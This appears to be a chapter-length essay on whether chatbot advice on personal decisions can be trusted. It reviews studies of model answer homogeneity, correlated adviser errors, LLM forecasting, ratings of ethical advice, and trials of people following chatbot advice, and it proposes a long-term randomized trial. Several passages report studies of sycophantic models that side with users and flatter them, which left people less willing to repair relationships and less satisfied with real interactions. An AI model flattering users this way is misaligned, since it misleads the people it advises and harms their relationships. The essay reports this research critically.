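People who ask for advice usually want an explanation rather than a choice from a list. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 real requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and had each model answer every request 50 times. A program converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and scored how similar they were, with 1 for identical answers. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

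Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. A similarity of 0.8 looks high next to the score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests, but answers to the same request share a topic and format whatever idea they express. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some excess similarity remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

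Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a common human idea. The researchers collected a few answers from people online but dropped them because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

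If several chatbots tell the woman that friendships fade with distance, they may likewise all be repeating what most people write. In that case, she could have learned the consensus from one of them, and the others' agreement would not be additional evidence that it is right. Asking for less obvious answers may help a little. Telling models to avoid clichés or the usual response reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not reliably increase the number of distinct ideas.

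### How often independent advisers should disagree

Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often independent advisers should disagree, assuming that the question has two possible answers and that all the advisers are equally likely to be right. They call a panel split when at least two advisers take each side.

Suppose there are 20 advisers, each independently right 90% of the time. All of them are right with probability 0.9²⁰ = 12.2%, and exactly one is wrong with probability 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 27.0%. The chance that all or all but one are wrong is negligible. In the remaining 61% of cases, the user sees a split with at least two advisers on each side, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time overall.

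If a panel splits less often than this calculation predicts, its members may be making their mistakes on the same questions. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall a "dissent deficit". They simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time and whose errors had a common cause. Equally accurate independent advisers would split on 95% of questions. With the stronger of two levels of dependence, the panel split on only 63%, about as often as seven independent advisers would. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million for independent advisers.

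Kohli's nine models disagreed far less than independent judges would. They were right 67.5% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent and every sentence pair equally hard, all nine would have been right on about 29 of the 1,000 pairs. Instead, all nine were right on 290. Some pairs were surely easier than others, which accounts for part of this excess. But difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and an independent panel's.

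Low disagreement between advisers is a sign of dependence only if easy questions and differences in skill don't explain it. Dependent advisers can also split evenly more often than independent ones, so a normal amount of disagreement doesn't prove independence. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, four advisers are all right half the time, split two against two 40% of the time, and all wrong 10% of the time. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are correlated. Independent advisers with the same accuracy would split two against two only 26% of the time. These results come from theory and simulation, and Sasahara and colleagues have not yet tested their measure on real panels.

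### Forecasting, where outcomes settle the question

Forecasting offers the strongest evidence that pooling models' estimates can work. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which 12 models estimated probabilities for 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. The accuracy of their median estimate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the pooled forecast of 925 people.

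Douven ran a harder test with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. The test used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

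The main difficulty was contamination. A model may have read the outcome of a question settled before its training data ended, and so be remembering the answer rather than predicting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of the questions settled before its training data ended and on 44.2% of those settled later. In an initial set of 208 questions, the pooled forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten large commercial models. On 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the difference was only 8.9%.

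On those 94 questions, the plain average of all 15 models scored 0.313, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Douven then fitted weights for the models on 160 earlier questions whose outcomes were known. The best weighted combination scored 0.241, better than any single model but only slightly better than always answering 50%. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, and a model's accuracy had little to do with its weight.

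The people betting on the site did much better than the models. In August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, market prices scored 0.132 on the initial set, about half the models' average of 0.266. Douven suggests that the two studies' results differ because the people in the earlier one each gave a single estimate, while traders keep revising theirs as they learn from one another. The models in Douven's test couldn't search the web, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting systems that can.

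### Verdicts that no outcome settles

Douven could show which models had correlated errors, fit the weights and detect contamination only because the outcomes were known. Surveys could provide known outcomes for claims about preference and satisfaction. For example, researchers could ask nine models to predict how satisfied people would be after moving for work, then calculate from the errors how many independent models the nine were equivalent to.

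The number would probably be small. The four models that predicted life satisfaction in 64 countries all predicted almost no difference between countries, and the six newer models that Powdthavee tested all predicted too little variation between people. Contamination could also make the models look more reliable than they are, because a model that had read the published German results might reproduce them from memory and still misjudge a case that nobody has studied.

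Researchers have no answer key for which life is more worthwhile, so they can't calculate how strongly the models' errors on that question are correlated, or whether the models are right more often than not. Sasahara and colleagues limit their method to questions with a correct answer, and warn that a system can hide legitimate disagreement if it treats a contested issue as settled for millions of users.

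Researchers could still measure how often models agree. Ten independent advisers would be unanimous on 90% of questions only if each gave the most common answer about 99% of the time. If ten chatbots were unanimous that often on choices that divide people, it would be hard to believe that their answers were independent. The woman can get more from a second chatbot by asking what the first one left out. If it mentions that her closest friends are also thinking of moving away, she can find out whether that is true, whereas a second recommendation to stay gives her nothing to check.

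## Trials of people who took a model's advice

Suppose the woman with the job offer asks a chatbot, finds the reply convincing, stays where she is and is glad of it five years later. Researchers can separately measure how good the advice seems, whether people follow it, and whether their lives go better afterwards. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, for example, people rated chatbots above human advisers but gave no more or less after talking to them.

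### How good the advice seems

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column, and two research teams have compared models' advice with his. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) used 20 dilemmas published after OpenAI had finished training the version of GPT-4 in the study. In one, a man has hidden from his spouse a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. A few resemble the woman's question, such as one from a young couple wondering whether to have children despite climate change. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style, then asked it to answer each dilemma at about the same length.

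In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics to rate replies to dilemmas without knowing which came from a model. Raters who saw one reply at a time found both sources about equally useful, at around 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Other raters saw both replies to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. The online group chose GPT-4's reply 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%. Only the online group's figure differs from an even split by more than chance could explain, and the experts made just 110 choices.

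Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues ran a larger comparison with a newer model, GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column and judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In the team's first study, 501 American adults rated a weaker model's moral explanations slightly above those of other participants. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

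Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked American adults to compare GPT-4's moral explanations with those of college-educated people. Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* that the raters found GPT-4's answers more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. They could also usually tell which answers came from a computer, most often by word choice and length.

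### Why people may prefer a wrong answer

Terwiesch and Meincke measured usefulness because they believed most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution. That is reasonable, but their ratings can't show whether the advice was correct. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, doubts that the average judgment of people quickly rating answers online is more reliable than the judgment of someone who has thought about the question for a long time.

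A simple calculation shows how little a 60% preference reveals. Suppose raters decide on the merits of the advice in a share *m* of their choices and on style in the rest. Let *b* be the share of dilemmas in which the model's advice is really better, and *s* the share of style-based choices that go to the model. Then the model wins

*mb* + (1 − *m*)*s*

of all choices. If raters always judge on merit, a 60% preference means that the model's advice was better in 60% of the dilemmas. But if they judge on merit only 30% of the time and like the model's style in seven cases out of ten, the model wins 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 61% of choices even though its advice was better in only 40% of the dilemmas.

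Style probably affects the ratings. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, though The Decoder reports that this did not fully explain its higher ratings. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Terwiesch and Meincke reduced the effect of style by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, and their raters had a fairly small preference for the model.

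Beliefs about who wrote the advice also affect the ratings. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked one group, before it saw any advice, whether it would rather hear from a human expert or an AI. It chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both replies with their sources labelled and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read them unlabelled and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time. The labels alone account for this seven-point difference, because the second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts. The first group's question was worded differently, which may explain part of the rise from 27.4%. *A moral Turing test* likewise found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed to be human, whoever had written them.

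Raters can also prefer advice that makes them behave worse. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people consulted either a model that readily took their side in a personal conflict or one that did not. Those who consulted the flattering model rated its answers higher in quality and trusted it more, but they were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in an imagined conflict and by 10% in a live chat about a real one. Some relationships may not be worth repairing, but a person who has heard only their own side defended is in a poor position to judge.

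Another problem with choices like the woman's is that the raters come from the same public whose writing trained the model. As with GPT-5.4's matches in the life-story experiment, high ratings may come partly from mistakes about money that the model and the raters share.

### Whether people follow the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Limbic AI, ran the largest of these trials that measured what people did afterwards. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

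The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, people discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, and in the ninth, the control, they discussed a hobby or interest. The eight covered every combination of three settings in GPT-4o's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general advice, and whether they included personal information about the participant. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

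Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings made no reliable difference. People who had discussed careers reported following the advice less often (64.8%) than those who had discussed health (73.0%).

Luettgau and colleagues found that the stakes had no reliable effect on whether people followed a model's advice. They used a language model to judge how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people followed even the advice in the highest categories. Among those who considered their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. People were also more likely to act on advice that surprised them, so the model was probably not just confirming plans they already had. But the researchers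 did not vary the stakes or how surprising the advice was, and people who raise serious problems may differ from others in many ways.

Whether people follow advice reveals little about its quality, which even professionals found hard to judge. To build a filter against harmful replies, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors grade examples of advice from safe to severely harmful. The graders' agreement was between 0.11 and 0.35, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. After the researchers discarded the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples, they trained a filter that separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. The filter blocked very few messages. On later inspection, the researchers considered 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 people would have received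 at least one.

### Whether their lives went better

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten sets of questions, about mood, sleep, anxiety, relationships and other matters, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed a hobby. Talking about a hobby had briefly lifted people's mood more than talking about a problem did, so the lower score doesn't mean that the advice made them unhappy. By the follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 below the control group to 0.04 above it.

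At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had personal information about them scored slightly higher (0.05) than people whose chatbot did not, but no higher than people who had talked about hobbies.

Those who followed the advice did improve more than those who ignored it, by 0.11 at the follow-up, but the gap was larger, at 0.17, for people given advice about their hobbies. Both gaps may arise because people who act on suggestions are more motivated to begin with, or because they report the improvement they think the researchers expect. When Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better, the two groups again gave similar answers.

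An average difference near zero could hide good advice for some people and bad advice for others. The researchers checked for this by counting people who developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or who got clearly worse. About 6% to 8% of people in each condition did, so personal advice doesn't seem to have harmed an unusual number of people. The count would not include a woman who gave up a job she would have loved and felt mildly bored three weeks later.

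The control group talked to the same chatbot about hobbies. It gave them advice too, and more than half of them followed it. The trial found that personal advice did no more for well-being than these chats, but it didn't compare either with talking to a friend or having no conversation at all. The control group was small, at about a ninth of the sample.

The study relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or wanted to seem cooperative. They had one session with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and companies have since released many better models. Most brought fairly minor problems, and three weeks is far too short to judge advice about a large one. Someone who took a job in another city on the chatbot's advice would hardly have moved by then.

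### The student app

A trial of the well-being app Flourish gave better results, at least partly because of its comparison group. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, enrolled 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in the autumn of 2024. Half were given the app and asked to use it at least two days a week, and the other half had to wait for it. The app's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, asked students how they felt and suggested activities such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment.

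After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it, by about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread between students). Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. Mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure of whether life seems meaningful and engaging, stayed level among students with the app and declined somewhat among the others. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

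These effects are small and uncertain. If the app did nothing, chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong as each significant one between 1% and 5% of the time, and Cachia and colleagues tested more than a dozen outcomes. Nearly 30% of students did not complete the final survey, though the losses were similar in both groups. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third holds shares in it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from receiving attention or expecting to feel better, since the waiting students had no substitute activity.

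Even a secure gain would be weak evidence that a model's own verdicts are reliable. Psychologists wrote the chatbot's instructions, and the company filled its library with activities, many of which researchers had already studied. A trial of the app therefore tests whether a model can deliver advice that experts have chosen, whereas the woman is asking the model to choose the advice.

### Trials in 2026 of relationship and career advice

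In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model remembered earlier conversations; for another, it had a summary of a survey the person had completed; and for a third, it had no personal information. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Seeking advice from the model could also affect how willing people said they were to seek it from other people. The main research questions covered closeness, reliance, willingness to share personal information and regret about sharing it. They did not include whether the advice improved anyone's relationships, and the trial had no comparison group that didn't talk to a model.

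Another trial does suggest an effect on relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people assigned to a sycophantic model became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people assigned to a more neutral one. A further study with 1,099 participants found that a single conversation with the model did not turn people against those they had complained about, so that may not be the explanation. If a chatbot's flattery makes friends seem less rewarding, the woman could put too little value on staying near hers when she makes her decision.

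The trial closest to her question is about careers. Soh and colleagues had people reflect on their career goals for four days, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. They ran the trial with students and then with a larger national sample, and followed participants for a month. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans.

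It is unclear whether becoming less committed to their career plans was good for the participants. The agent may have helped them notice that a plan didn't suit them, or it may have made them doubt one that did. The trial's main outcomes came from questionnaires about career identity, which can measure a loss of commitment but not whether it was justified. Finding that out would require knowing how their careers went.

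### A trial that could test the verdict

A better trial would begin with people who face a real decision, such as a few thousand who hold job offers in other cities. Each would describe the offer in writing. Researchers would then randomly assign them to get advice from a model, advice from a person, or no advice. The human adviser could be a career counsellor or, to apply Mill's test, someone who had tried both moving for a job and staying. Without the group advised by a person, the trial couldn't show whether a model trained on many people's writing advises better than one person does.

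The follow-up would have to last about five years, since in the German survey the newlyweds' gain in satisfaction had nearly vanished by then. A trial of a few thousand people would probably also be too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's advice changes what 16 people in 100 do, and that each changed decision adds 0.3 points to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The average gain across the group is then 0.048 points. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the trial needs about 27,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Recording everyone's satisfaction beforehand would reduce this to about 17,000 per group if earlier and later ratings had a correlation of 0.6.

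This design would still mix up the quality of a model's verdicts with people's willingness to follow them. To test the verdicts themselves, researchers would have to randomise the decision. The economist Steven Levitt did something like this in *Heads or Tails* (2021), where people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job, used a coin toss to help them make it. Those whose toss came up for change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later than those whose toss came up for leaving things as they were.

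In a version for advice, a model and a human adviser would each record a verdict on every case before the toss, without showing it to the participant. If the model's verdicts are good, people whose toss matched the model's verdict should be more satisfied five years later than people whose toss didn't. The same tosses would test the human adviser. Any model in use at the start would be obsolete by the end, but researchers could give the stored descriptions to a new model and score its verdicts against the outcomes, provided that neither the descriptions nor the outcomes had leaked into its training data.

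Some problems would remain. People who let a coin influence a decision are probably nearly indifferent, so the results might not apply to people with a strong preference. People whose moves went badly might stop answering surveys. In the version that compares advisers, many people in the group without advice would ask a chatbot anyway, which would make the groups more alike.

The outcomes would also test some of the three claims in a verdict better than others. Satisfaction ratings would test the claim about satisfaction directly. Asking people whether they would choose the same way again would provide some evidence about preference, though L. A. Paul would object that their values may have changed in the meantime. Researchers could also record how often people saw their friends and what they achieved at work, but these records would not show which life was more worthwhile.
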